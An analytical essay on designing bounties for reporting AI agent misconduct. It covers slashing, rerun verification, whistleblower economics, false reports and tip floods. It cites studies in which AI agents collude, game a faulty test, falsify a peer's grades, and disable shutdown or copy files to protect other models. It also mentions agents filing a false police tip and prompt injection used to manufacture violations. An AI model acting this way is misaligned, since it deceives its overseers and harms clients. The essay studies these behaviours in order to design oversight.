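Ethereum has so far managed with volunteers searching for violations. According to eth2book.info, whoever adds a block to the blockchain could copy a report and claim the reward, so the system pays that participant instead of the person who found the evidence. Enough people have searched anyway, since the system needs only one. But Ethereum's violations are unusually easy to recognise, and an agent bounty that depended on goodwill would need volunteers willing to read through logs. Such a bounty should at least record who submitted the evidence first.

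Collusion is harder to fix with money. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) proves that a large enough group of validators can coordinate an attack without losing its stakes, even when the system rewards people for reporting the attack, because the group controls the process that imposes the penalties. The proof assumes an idealised system and a very large coalition. For AI agents, the result is a reason to give the final decision to a court, an agency or another adjudicator that the operators do not control.

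### What rerunning a model cannot show

Suppose the payment company ran its agent on EigenAI, and a challenger disputed the forged approval. The committee would run the same model on the same request and get the same forgery, byte for byte. It would rule in the operator's favour, because the operator had run the model it promised. A challenge can therefore expose an operator that substituted a cheaper model or altered an answer, but not misconduct by the promised model itself.

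An agent's task is also harder to rerun than a single question to a model. The payment agent looks up orders, reads messages and sends instructions to a bank, and the systems it calls may respond differently the next time. Alves and colleagues plan to add signed records of these calls to their receipts. Until then, a committee can't reliably repeat a task that depends on such calls.

An outsider may not know what to challenge. EigenAI encrypts requests and answers, so everyone but the client sees only hashes and receipts. Outsiders can have verifiers rerun randomly chosen tasks, but they can't read the logs to find a suspicious payment. Publishing the logs would help challengers but would expose every client's business.

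Signatures prove more than reruns in some cases. If the operator signed one record showing that a manager had approved an invoice and another showing that nobody had, the two would prove that one was false. Cochinescu's system penalises such contradictions, but it can't catch someone who lies consistently. If the operator's record contradicts the supplier's, the signatures don't show which of them lied, and the case goes to an outside adjudicator.

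Those who write the rules can make more violations provable. For example, a client could require its managers to sign approvals with a digital key that the agent doesn't have. Anyone with the records could then cheaply prove a violation by showing that a payment lacks a valid signature. Cheap checks also ease the verifier's dilemma, because a check that costs one cent is worth making for a $10,000 bounty even if only one payment in 500,000 is improper.

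Deception and misuse of access are harder to reduce to such a rule. An agent may have permission to read a client's supplier list to match invoices but not to help a competitor, and the log entry for opening the file could look the same either way. To judge why the agent opened it, an adjudicator would need to see what the agent did next, and perhaps its instructions and messages. The digital key has a similar weakness, because a manager the agent had misled about an invoice would still produce a valid signature.

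## AI agents as reporters of other agents

To judge why the payment agent opened a client's supplier list, an adjudicator needs the agent's messages and a record of what it did next. Other AI agents often see both. A supplier's agent receives the payment along with the approval, and a client's agent may exchange messages with the payment agent all day. These agents read faster than human clerks and have no careers that reporting could harm. But they have no use for money, so a $2m bounty can influence them only indirectly.

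### Who collects the money

Some agents exist only to look for violations. An auditor or challenger runs such an agent over the operator's logs and keeps any bounty, as with any other tool. The bounty has to motivate only the people who decide whether to run the agent, and they weigh the expected payout against the cost of running it.

Agents come across violations while doing other work. Suppose the supplier's agent is matching payments to invoices and notices an approval from a manager who left the customer's company a month earlier. The bounty would go to the supplier, which would weigh it against the risk of losing the customer. At a 30% chance of success, a $10,000 bounty is worth $3,000. If the customer brings in $50,000 a year in profit and would take a year to replace, reporting pays only if the risk of losing it is below 6%. That is a demanding condition, but less demanding than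 the one the engineer faced, where the risk of retaliation had to be below 1% even if success were certain. Owners of agents may therefore respond to smaller bounties than employees do.

The payment company's own agents might notice the forgery too, but a bounty gives the company no reason to let them report it, because the company would forfeit $10m and collect $2m.

An agent that reports a violation it took part in is an accomplice. Suppose two companies' agents take turns winning contracts that they should be competing for. A scheme could spare the owner whose agent reports first and take the other owner's stake. This works only if the agents have different owners, because someone who owns both has no rival who might report first.

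A bounty could also influence the agent more directly. The payment itself can't reinforce the behaviour that earned it, because it arrives months or years after the report, when the agent has finished its task and the owner may have replaced the model. A developer could instead train the model with a score for correct reports, but its tendency to report would then be equally strong whether a case was worth $10,000 or $2m. Or the owner could describe the payoff in the agent's instructions and hope that the model acts like a person who wants the money.

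### Proposals for paying agents

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, propose versions of all three arrangements. Their bounty pool is for working agents. An agent in a market can flag behavior by a rival that would be very unlikely under honest competition, such as taking turns to win bids. A human or automated overseer checks the flag, and the agent receives a bounty from the pool if the flag holds up. The agent's objective then includes both its ordinary work and finding violations.

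They also suggest "shadow agents" that watch messages, prices and shared memory without taking part in the market, and are rewarded only for detecting hidden coordination. They propose that the first colluding agent to break away and hand over its logs should escape punishment and keep its earnings, while later reporters get less.

Idowu and colleagues have not tested any of this, and they list reasons why it might fail. An agent may have learned to collude without any internal representation of doing so, so it would have nothing to confess. Its report may rest on probabilities that nobody can check. The threat of punishment is weak if an owner can reset or copy an agent and start again with a clean record. Agents might also take turns colluding and reporting each other to collect the rewards.

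Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, go further and design a full contract for accomplices. It is meant for robots and other machines that share a pool of tasks and might conspire to keep rivals out. Each agent posts a stake, called an "honesty deposit", when it joins. An agent that wants to report a conspiracy sends the system's manager an encrypted notice with a ring signature, which proves that a member of a group signed it without revealing which one. The manager then locks the reward in a smart contract, a program that holds money on a blockchain and pays it out under fixed rules. The reporter adds its own deposit from an anonymous account and sends its evidence.

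The manager checks the report by watching whether the accused agents do what it predicted. If they do, they forfeit their honesty deposits, and the contract pays the reporter and returns its reporting deposit. If they don't, the reporter loses that deposit. Only the first valid report earns anything, and only if it is made before the harm begins.

Suppose three agents conspire, each with an honesty deposit of 1,000, and the reward for reporting is 3,000. All three forfeit their deposits, so that the reporter looks as guilty as the others, but the reporter still ends up 2,000 ahead.

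The deposit has to be large enough to make reporting worth more than the conspiracy. If *n* conspirators divide all *M* tasks among themselves and earn a profit of *u* on each task, every one of them makes *M × u ÷ n*. A reporter gains the deposits of the other *n − 1*. Reporting therefore pays if the deposit *D* satisfies

*D ≥ M × u ÷ [n × (n − 1)]*

Pairs are the hardest to break up because the reporter gains only one deposit, so *D* must be at least half of *M × u*. With 1,000 tasks and a profit of 100 on each, breaking up a pair requires a deposit of 50,000, while a group of five requires only 5,000. The formula leaves out what the conspirators save by skipping work, which would raise the required deposit.

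The contract has weaknesses as a model for AI agent bounties. It pays out everything the conspirators forfeit, so an operator that owned all three agents could recover its whole loss by having one of them report in time. The reporter's anonymity is also limited. A ring signature can hide the reporter among ten agents, but if only two of them conspired, the one that didn't report knows who did. The contract would also pay nothing for reporting the forged approval, because the payment has gone through by the time anyone notices the forgery.

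### Whether payoffs change what agents do

Liu and colleagues tested the contract mostly in simulation. In their main runs, they placed one genuine reporter in each protected group, so the results show how reporting would affect the conspirators' earnings but not whether an agent would choose to report.

In a second set of tests, which comes closer to that question, Liu and colleagues described the payoffs to language models and measured how often the models chose to collude. With no deposit and the models' randomness turned off, every model always colluded. Gemini stopped completely at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek at 2,000. At the highest randomness setting, it took deposits of 3,000 to 4,000 to bring every model's collusion rate close to zero. Removing the reward at a deposit of 500 raised GPT's collusion rate from 53% to 67%, and removing anonymity at a deposit of 1,000 raised DeepSeek's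 from 63% to 85%.

A small demonstration tested the contract with two robot arms and a robot car. Without the contract, one arm offered the car a share of its profit to block the other arm, and the car invited the arms to bid against each other. With the contract, the models avoided collusion, and several offered to report it.

Money in the instructions can therefore change what a model chooses, at least when it reads about the money before acting. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested agents that had got used to breaking a rule together. Two agents each checked some code, then accepted or rejected each other's work. The rule let an agent accept only if it had seen the other's complete log, but the channel between them could not carry a complete log, so an agent that followed the rule had to reject every time. The reward usually favoured accepting. For each of three models, Cahyono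 saved the histories of 15 pairs after both agents had accepted twice, then resumed each history under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents went on accepting.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, with an unexplained penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
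| The same penalty, with an audit message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward started the collusion. Removing the reward did not reliably end it, and neither did a penalty of the same size. The audit message had a clear effect on only one model. A bounty introduced after agents have worked together for months may therefore have much less effect than the tests by Liu and colleagues suggest, unless the owner also clears the agents' memories.

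The misconduct in this experiment was mild. The agents accepted a summary because they could not follow the rule. When Cahyono lengthened the channel so that full logs fitted and planted faulty work, the colluding agents accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Agents that have learned to bend an unworkable rule may therefore still reject work with real faults.

### What agents report when nobody pays them

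An agent has to notice a violation before it can report one, and agents in a team appear to look for violations less than agents working alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers running on the same model. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit. The agents could not do both, so they had to choose between safety and money.

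With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. Teams tested the finished software less often, found fewer of its failures, and were less likely to try to fix those they found. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. On a second task, a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, and the link between the gap and neglected checks was weaker.

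Telling every programming agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, nor did having the agents review each other's work. Putting one agent in charge of safety worked better. In the sepsis task, it raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points on average, and by 32 points when the manager also wrote down the safety requirements. A bounty open to every agent in a team resembles telling every agent that it is responsible, so an operator or client would probably do better to give one agent the job of reporting. The evidence is indirect, because the safety lead could repair the software itself and didn't have to report to anyone. It is also limited to Anthropic's models.

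Agents that do notice something often don't mention it unless asked. In *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, Guey, Jahangir and colleagues (2026) gave assistants simple jobs, like checking a reservation, and planted a note in which one AI asked another to do something harmful, such as cancel the booking and hide the change. Without instructions to report, four models told their user in 16 of 128 sessions that they had found a message for another AI. When the researchers added one sentence asking to be told about such messages, the models reported them in 127 of 128 sessions.

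When a simple letter-substitution code disguised the note, adding the same sentence raised reports from none to 70 of 128 sessions, without any payment. GPT-5.6 Sol reported the message in all 32 of its sessions, Gemini 3 Flash in 26 and Qwen3.5 in 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported it in only 4, but filters or errors stopped its other 28 sessions early. The assistants had an unusually good reason to read the note, because their jobs required a reference code that appeared only there.

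Reporting someone to an outside authority is a much bigger step than telling a user about a suspicious note. Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of reporting in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, using a set of test cases called WhistleBench. According to *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the tests count an attempt when, for example, an agent emails a compliance team, an official or a journalist without its user's approval. Rates varied widely between model families, fell as the agent's task became more complex, and rose when the instructions urged it to act morally. The effect of complexity is a problem for bounties, because agents at work usually have complicated tasks.

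An agent may also hold back to protect the agent it would be reporting. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from several developers, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Potter and colleagues told each model about its past dealings with another AI, then gave it a task that could lead to that AI being shut down. All eight sometimes tried to prevent the shutdown by slipping errors into their answers, disabling the shutdown process, pretending to comply, or copying the other model's files elsewhere. They did this more often for a peer that had been cooperative, up to 99% of the time, but also did it for one they recognised as uncooperative. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models that had to grade a peer falsified its scores when they thought nobody was watching,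 but graded it accurately otherwise.

A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the behaviour in five of the models but found that they protected a human employee from dismissal about as much as they protected an AI from shutdown. This suggests a general reluctance to get a colleague removed rather than solidarity among machines. Either motive could weaken a bounty scheme, because an agent that expects its report to lead to a shutdown may leave things out, perhaps most often about the agents it works with most closely, whose violations it is best placed to see.

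Agents can pick up the misconduct they were supposed to report. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted in the record, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. One exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated. In all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test, though this isn't the same as reporting the teammate.

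An AI reviewer whose only job was to judge the code approved 1 of 172 cheats. 59 of 172 workers cheated after seeing a cheat, even though the reviewer had marked nearly all of those cheats as rejected. This is a good reason to rely on agents with no stake in the task and to keep them apart from the workers.

Vaid also found that reports are useful even when nobody investigates them. When agents could see one cheater, 61 of 80 cheated. A single warning in the team's chat cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But once the cheat had been accepted into the shared record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A note in the shared record instead of the chat made almost no difference. In the larger networks, Vaid had planted the agents that gave the warnings, so the experiments show what a warning achieves but not how often agents would give one unprompted. A bounty that requires a proven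 violation and a forfeiture would pay nothing for a warning that prevented the violation.

### Permission to report

An agent that sends evidence to an outsider on its own initiative may break its owner's confidentiality rules. *AIs as Whistleblowers* therefore argues that AI companies should give the agents they use internally an official channel for reporting misconduct, and train them to use it. In one example, an agent is tuning a training system when it notices that an outside account can reach unreleased models. It traces this access to its own user, who has also switched off the security alerts. The agent reports this through the channel without telling the user.

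The essay offers draft rules for such an agent. Before reporting, the agent should weigh how likely and how serious the misconduct is, whether it lacks context that an employee would have, whether it can investigate without alerting the culprit, and how much time investigating would take from its real task. For example, if it sees that somebody has removed three safety tests, it should first look up the reason. If two senior engineers approved the change and better tests have replaced the old ones, it should not file a report.

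Slavkovik and colleagues sketch formal rules for a similar system. Reports go first to the company's compliance staff, and then to an independent auditor or a regulator if the matter is urgent or the company fails to act. Each reporter gets a pseudonym that only designated investigators can trace. A disclosure that bypasses the authorised channels does not count as whistleblowing and gets no protection. The rules cover reports about the company that makes or deploys the agent. Slavkovik and colleagues find reporting on other agents the hardest case to argue, because it is unclear how much one agent learns about another.

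The main objection to letting agents report is that they often lack context. An agent that sees one file can mistake a legitimate instruction for fraud, and even a small error rate produces many false alarms across thousands of agents. According to *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in October that its agents had filed a false murder tip with the Philadelphia police. An official channel would at least have sent such a report to someone who could check it before the police had to.

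Secrecy is another difficulty, because an agent that suspects its own user needs somewhere to store evidence out of the user's sight, and perhaps a way to reason without the user reading along. *AIs as Whistleblowers* acknowledges that a badly behaved agent could use the same hiding place to scheme, and recommends giving reviewers and monitors access to it. The paper treats employees' privacy as a smaller concern, because agents would see only what their permissions already allow and companies plan extensive monitoring anyway. That reasoning is weaker outside AI companies. Slavkovik and colleagues discuss a smart home that calls the police about a teenager's marijuana, and argue for very strong privacy protection at home.

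Companies also have little reason to install agents that might expose them. Slavkovik and colleagues point to the cost, the loss of an information advantage over users, and the risk that intruders will steal secrets through the reporting channel. They also ask whether the EU's whistleblower directive protects an engineer who builds a reporting agent instead of reporting personally. According to *AIs as Whistleblowers*, regulation may have to require AI reporting, as it already requires reporting policies for human employees.

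The essay argues that there is less need for agents to report other agents, because a company can inspect and correct an AI that misbehaves of its own accord, at least until AI systems learn to resist correction. But this assumes the company wants to know about the misbehavior. An operator with $10m at stake may prefer not to inspect its payment agent, and then a report from another agent could be the only way to discover a violation.

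Developers' published guidance gives little support to agents that report on their own initiative. *AIs as Whistleblowers* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which describes the model's behaviour in tests. The model sometimes reported wrongdoing without authorisation, but only in scenarios where the organisation was deliberately hiding serious harm. Anthropic called this "unintended behavior" and advised against giving the model powerful tools in settings where it might see evidence of such wrongdoing. Under OpenAI's model spec, its rules for model behaviour, models should disclose the side effects of their own actions, such as deleting a user's files. Neither passage directs a model to report another agent to an outside body.

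A bounty scheme would therefore need the owner to authorise reporting and provide the channel. *Got a rogue AI?* (Euronews, September 2026) described a new hotline that encourages agents to report each other. The supplier could simply instruct its agent to flag suspicious approvals to a named employee, who would decide whether to file a claim. That would avoid most of the objections, but the report would then depend on someone who may want to keep the customer.

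### Whether an AI reporter is a third party

If the payment company runs a second agent to watch the first, the company writes the second agent's instructions, decides which logs it sees, and receives its reports. The second agent is therefore a form of internal monitoring, and all the operator's reasons for not looking apply to it. In the experiment by Guey and colleagues, one sentence in the instructions made the difference between 16 and 127 reports, so an operator that would rather not know could probably silence the second agent by deleting a line.

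Its reports should therefore count as the operator's own. If the operator passes one on, it has reported itself and can claim remission, but paying it a bounty as well would only shrink the penalty. If it withholds the report, the rule against ignoring alerts could apply. However, that rule gives the operator a reason to run a watcher that rarely raises alerts, or no watcher at all. To prevent this, the scheme could prescribe the reporting instruction and send a copy of every alert straight to the adjudicator. Similarly, Idowu and colleagues recommend that the people who tune agents for performance have no control over the thresholds for detecting misconduct.

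A reporter with a different owner can still share the accused agent's weaknesses if both run on the same model. A second copy of a model adds little if it overlooks the same violations as the first. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model are more likely to settle on the same collusive strategy without communicating, and recommend mixing models from different developers.

However, running agents on different models does not guarantee their independence. Cahyono replaced one agent of a colluding pair with a newcomer on another model and kept the reward in place. The pair was colluding again within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. All eight models that Potter and colleagues tested protected their peers, whoever had built them. A reporter that shares a model with the accused can still be effective. The safety leads that were effective in Srinivasan and colleagues' study ran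 on the same model as their teams. In these experiments, an agent's role and its history with the accused mattered at least as much as its model. Cahyono's newcomers, which had no history with their partners, never accepted unverified work when there was no reward for it.

The company that built the model also has an interest in what the agent reports. Slavkovik and colleagues observe that an agent has at least two masters, its user and its producer, and that only the producer can change its internal workings. If the payment agent and the supplier's agent both run on one developer's model, each proven forgery is bad publicity for that developer, and the developer could train the model to disclose less about agents that run on it. These studies don't show any developer doing this, but an adjudicator could check by presenting several models with the same planted violation and comparing how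 often each reports it.

A scheme can apply different tests of independence for different purposes. The supplier has its own money and its own reasons to report, so it should be able to claim a bounty for what its agent finds, even if that agent runs on the same model as the payment agent. But clients shouldn't treat the lack of a report from such an agent as evidence that the payment agent behaved well.

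## False reports, floods of tips and manufactured violations

The supplier's agent can check thousands of approvals against the customer's staff list with almost no effort, and it can just as easily file thousands of accusations, true or false. A bounty can therefore attract many reports and still fail, because the adjudicator can't pick out the good ones or because reporters helped cause the violations.

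### Lying for a bounty

European critics of whistleblower rewards often argue that they encourage people to invent accusations. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, worked out when a reward makes lying worthwhile. In their model, a company decides whether to break the law, and an employee who knows what it did decides whether to report it. The court convicts an innocent company with probability *a* and acquits a guilty one with probability *b*. The employee receives a reward *R* after a conviction and pays a penalty *f* after an acquittal. Retaliation costs the employee *P* in both cases. An honest report pays if

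*(1 − b) × R − b × f − P > 0*

and a false one pays if

*a × R − (1 − a) × f − P > 0*

The scheme works only if honest reports pay and false ones don't.

Suppose the payment company's engineer could receive $2m, the adjudicator rejects 20% of honest reports and accepts 20% of false ones, and the company can't retaliate. An honest report is profitable on average if the penalty for a rejected report is below $8m. A false one is profitable on average if the penalty is below $0.5m, which is more than many engineers own. An engineer with $200,000 in savings might lose all of it by lying, but would still gain $240,000 on average. Buccirossi and colleagues therefore recommend criminal penalties for people who fabricate evidence.

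Greater accuracy also deters liars. If the adjudicator were wrong only 5% of the time, a fine of about $105,000 would be enough. Copies of the agent's logs held by a third party would help, because the engineer could not easily forge a violation that matched them. Demanding stronger proof is different, because it protects innocent operators but also clears more guilty ones, and honest employees may then stop reporting.

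Retaliation deters liars as well as honest reporters. With the 20% error rate, an expected retaliation loss of $0.5m makes lying unprofitable even without a penalty. If better protection cuts that loss to $0.1m, lying becomes profitable again unless the penalty is at least $375,000. Schemes that protect reporters well therefore need to punish fabrication too. If nobody knows how accurate the adjudicator is, Buccirossi and colleagues' formula *R = f + 2P* gives a safe combination of bounty (*R*), penalty (*f*) and retaliation loss (*P*), provided the adjudicator is right more often than not. For the $2m bounty, a $1m penalty and a $0.5m retaliation loss would satisfy the formula.

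A failed case doesn't prove that the employee who reported it lied, so in a fuller version of the model, the employee pays the penalty only if a second trial finds that they fabricated evidence. This gives honest employees with weak cases much less to fear.

Someone who can make an accusation can also sell their silence. If a report would give a guilty operator an 80% chance of losing its $10m stake, the operator would pay up to $8m to prevent it. The engineer could expect at most $1.6m from reporting, so both would gain from a secret deal. In the model, when such deals cost nothing to arrange, only a reward larger than the company's fine prevents them, but a reward that large would make it profitable to stage violations. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that no program should force employees to report internally first, because that gives guilty managers a chance to buy them off. Buying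 silence is harder if many people can read the logs.

Deliberately false reports seem to be rare. An article in FREE Policy Briefs, a series by academic economists, mentions "very few anecdotal cases" of malicious or false reports under American programs. Buccirossi and colleagues cite Engstrom's finding that professional repeat plaintiffs did not dominate a sample of more than 4,000 qui tam suits. When court rulings raised the rewards, Dey and colleagues found more settlements, not a surge of worthless claims. But this evidence would not include lies that convinced a court.

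Weak cases are much more common. Figures cited in Casey and Niblett's *Noise Reduction* show that by September 2009 the government had won a settlement or judgment in 95% of the 1,134 qui tam suits that the Justice Department joined, but in only 6% of the 3,920 that it declined. Many of the people behind the unsuccessful suits probably believed what they alleged.

### Why a larger bounty makes each report less informative

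A larger bounty leads people with weaker evidence to report. *Whistleblowing bounties and informational effects* (Nan, Tang and Zhang, 2024) shows that a report is then weaker evidence of fraud, while the absence of a report is stronger evidence that no fraud took place. The table illustrates this with invented figures for 1,000 operators, 100 of which have had a violation.

| | Small bounty | Large bounty |
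|---|---|---|
| Share of violations that employees report | 30% | 80% |
| Share of innocent operators that employees report | 1% | 10% |
| Number of reports | 39 | 170 |
| Share of reports that are correct | 77% | 47% |
| Share of unreported operators with a violation | 7% | 2% |

The larger bounty exposes many more violations, but more than half of the reports are wrong. The adjudicator therefore has to investigate each report before acting on it, but can worry less about operators that nobody reports.

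A lack of reports is reassuring only if employees would have noticed a violation. An operator may have no reports because it deletes its logs after a week. Nan and colleagues' model reflects this, because it favours encouraging more reports when insiders are better informed and when fraud is more likely to begin with. According to HKUST, they suggest encouraging more reports at companies prone to fraud and during economic booms. Applied to AI agents, this would mean offering the largest bounties for reports on operators whose agents have misbehaved before and whose staff can read the logs.

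Bad reports also cost money to review. If an adjudicator receives 1,000 reports, 2% of them are true and each costs $500 to review, the total is $500,000, or $25,000 for each true report. That is cheap if the forfeiture for a violation is $10m. If the forfeiture is $50,000 and the reporter receives 20% of it, only $15,000 is left after the bounty and the review costs. If AI tools tripled the number of reports without adding any true ones, the review cost for each true report would rise to $75,000.

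Automatic screening could cut the cost. Suppose software checks each report for $5 and rejects 90% of the bad ones but also 10% of the good ones. The adjudicator would then review 116 reports, and each of the 18 true findings would cost $3,500. The two reporters whose good reports the software rejected would need a way to appeal.

An adjudicator with a fixed budget may leave most reports unread. If employees report half of all violations but the adjudicator can review only a fifth of the reports, it learns of 10% of violations. At that level, the operator with $10m at stake still preferred not to look for violations itself, even with 75% remission. The adjudicator would have to review about a third of the reports to change that. Casey and Niblett give the example of Harry Markopolos, who sent the SEC evidence about Bernard Madoff's fraud over nine years. The SEC had too few staff to pursue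 every tip and chose among them by crude criteria, so it failed to recognise that his was one of the best.

### Two prolific tipsters and a flood of AI-written reports

A few people can overwhelm a whistleblower program with tips. According to Carlton Fields, two people sent the SEC about 7,000 tips in fiscal 2023 and 14,000 in fiscal 2024, or 38% and 56% of the yearly totals in Arnold & Porter (2024). Excluding their tips, the SEC received about 11,000 in each of those years. In fiscal 2025 the same two people sent about 12,000 tips, or 44% of the total, an average of 16 a day each.

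These figures don't show that the two were after money. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025. But this rule applies only to award claims, so it doesn't stop someone who only sends tips.

AI has made the same problem worse for bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report security flaws in software. In May 2026 the code-hosting site GitHub described a sharp rise in reports that demonstrated no real security risk, and it began requiring a working demonstration of each flaw. It said some other programs had shut down entirely. In July it announced a limit on submissions from researchers without a track record and moved its highest rewards to an invitation-only program (GitHub, 2026).

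Google closed part of its open-source bug bounty program on 1 October, according to Markovic (2026) in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. It stopped accepting reports of flaws in the open-source products the program covers, such as the programming language Go. Google blamed automated submissions, most of them invalid, and promised an update in early 2027. It directed researchers to its other programs in the meantime.

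According to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, OpenAI more than quadrupled its typical rewards for medium, high and critical flaws in November and pays extra for high-quality reports. Its engineers use its models to reproduce flaws, which probably makes reports easier to check. A bounty program for agent misconduct could handle a flood of tips in the same way if software could test the claims, as it could for a missing digital signature. Claims that an agent had misled a client would be harder to handle, because somebody would have to read the messages and judge them.

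### Waiting for a bigger award

A reporter who receives a share of the forfeiture may gain by letting the violations continue. Suppose the operator forfeits $1m for each forged approval, the engineer receives 20%, and the agent forges one approval a month. An engineer who can prove *n* forgeries can claim *n* × $200,000 now. If nobody else reports first, the claim will grow by $200,000 next month. Waiting pays if the chance that someone else reports within the month is below *1 ÷ (n + 1)*.

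If that chance is 10%, the engineer has reason to wait until the ninth forgery, when the bounty has grown from $0.2m to $1.8m. If each forgery does $1.5m of harm, the eight extra forgeries cost the clients $12m.

Even an engineer who isn't greedy may have reason to wait before reporting. With a 30% chance of success, the same engineer needed evidence of nine forgeries before the bounty outweighed the risk of retaliation. Making the operator forfeit its whole stake at the first violation would remove the reason to wait, but it would also weaken the operator's incentive to prevent further ones.

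The SEC cuts awards for delay because evidence may become harder to obtain or the time limit for bringing a case may pass. A scheme for AI agents could go further and base the bounty only on violations that happened before the reporter had the evidence, or within a few weeks afterwards. The operator's access records would help establish when the reporter had it, since they show when an engineer opened a log. A strict deadline would shut out employees who hesitated because they were afraid, or who spent months trying to persuade their managers to act. The scheme should therefore pause the deadline while an internal report is pending.

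### Tricking an agent into a violation

A reporter who can't find a violation may try to cause one. Casey and Niblett saw no evidence that people provoked fraud for rewards on any significant scale, but they were writing about human employees. A supplier who wants a forged approval has to find a clerk willing to forge it, and a single refusal can expose the plot. A clerk who agrees could lose their job or go to prison, and would remember who had asked.

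An AI agent has no job to lose and may not remember earlier attempts. A supplier seeking a bounty can hide an instruction in an invoice (prompt injection), and can practise beforehand if the same model is on sale. Suppose one such invoice in 1,000 succeeds and each costs $1 to prepare. Sending 5,000 of them costs $5,000 and has a 99% chance of producing at least one manufactured violation, so even a $10,000 bounty would make the attempt profitable. An employee who can edit the agent's instructions would find this even easier.

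The operator still needs to know about the weakness, because a thief could exploit it too. GitHub's bug bounty treats prompt injection as the user's responsibility if the user chose to give the AI tool the harmful content. That is reasonable when users decide what the tool reads. The payment agent has to read invoices from strangers, so the same rule would excuse an operator that left it unprotected. A scheme could instead pay a fixed fee to anyone who demonstrates the weakness on a test copy of the agent, and reserve shares of the stake for violations that the reporter did not provoke.

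A competitor might set a trap just to make the operator lose its stake, and withholding the bounty would not stop that. The operator should be able to recover part of the stake if the agent's records show a deliberate trap. If it could recover the whole stake, it would have little reason to protect the agent.

### Making unsuccessful reporters pay

Casey and Niblett argue that the cost of a qui tam suit is useful because it deters people with weak evidence from suing. In their example, the government has contracts with 1,000 firms, and 100 of them could each gain $6m by cheating. A firm caught cheating pays $20m, but the agency can investigate only 50 firms. If it picks them at random, a cheating firm has a 5% chance of being investigated and an expected penalty of $1m, which is less than the $6m it gains.

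Some employees have proof of fraud, while others have a hunch that is right one time in ten. Reporting costs either of them $250,000 in damage to their career. If *D* is the amount the firm pays, *c* the cost of reporting and *p* the chance of success, reporting is worthwhile when the reporter's share is above

*c ÷ (p × D)*

That share comes to 1.25% for employees with proof and 12.5% for those with a hunch. Any share in between brings in only people with proof. If half of the cheating firms have an employee with proof, the agency can investigate all 50, and the expected penalty rises to $10m, which is enough to deter cheating.

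At a share of 25%, everyone with a hunch also reports. Casey and Niblett consider an agency that receives 100 accurate tips and 400 inaccurate ones. If it chose 50 at random, it would catch ten cheats. They put the expected penalty at $4m, but ten out of 100 is a 10% chance of being caught, which makes it $2m. Cheating is profitable at either figure, so a larger reward can lead to more fraud.

A cost imposed only on failed reports deters people with hunches without discouraging people with proof. By Casey and Niblett's formula, if a failed report cost another $500,000, hunches would not be worth reporting until the reporter's share exceeded 35%, which is more than the SEC or the False Claims Act pays. The threshold for employees with proof would stay at 1.25%. Qui tam suits work somewhat like this, because the government bears the remaining costs of cases it joins, while reporters must pay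 for the others or find a lawyer who will. The government succeeds in 95% of the cases it joins, which suggests that it can recognise strong evidence, though it may also be better at litigating.

This filter also keeps out honest people who can't afford to lose or can't predict how a court will rule, and few could predict that while the rules for AI agents are unsettled. Small cases would disappear, because no lawyer will fight a lawsuit for part of a $10,000 bounty.

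A deposit that reporters lose if their report is rejected is a cheaper filter. A $500 deposit would pay for the review of each rejected report, and with a $10,000 bounty, only people with a better than 4.8% chance of success would gain on average by reporting. But the deposit has to grow with the bounty. With a $2m bounty, discouraging someone with a 2% chance of success would take a deposit of about $41,000.

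A company whose business is checking agents could raise that sum, but a clerk at the payment company probably couldn't. The scheme could waive the deposit for verified employees, or let a lawyer or charity post it for them. Casey and Niblett also warn that an agency may prefer to keep deposits rather than investigate good tips. Lost deposits should therefore go to a fund that the adjudicator doesn't control.

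### Track records and limits on reports

GitHub filters researchers by reputation instead of money. They can join its invitation-only program after one critical finding, two high-severity ones, four medium or seven low. That program pays three to four times as much as the public one, and its maximum reward for a critical flaw is at least $30,000, compared with $10,000. Newcomers to the public program get up to four submissions to establish a record.

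Relying on a reporter's reputation suits people who report regularly. The payment company's engineer may report only once in a lifetime, with excellent evidence but no track record. Building a reputation also requires a lasting identity, which a frightened employee may not want. Challengers could build a record under a pseudonym, but employees with access to the logs need a separate route.

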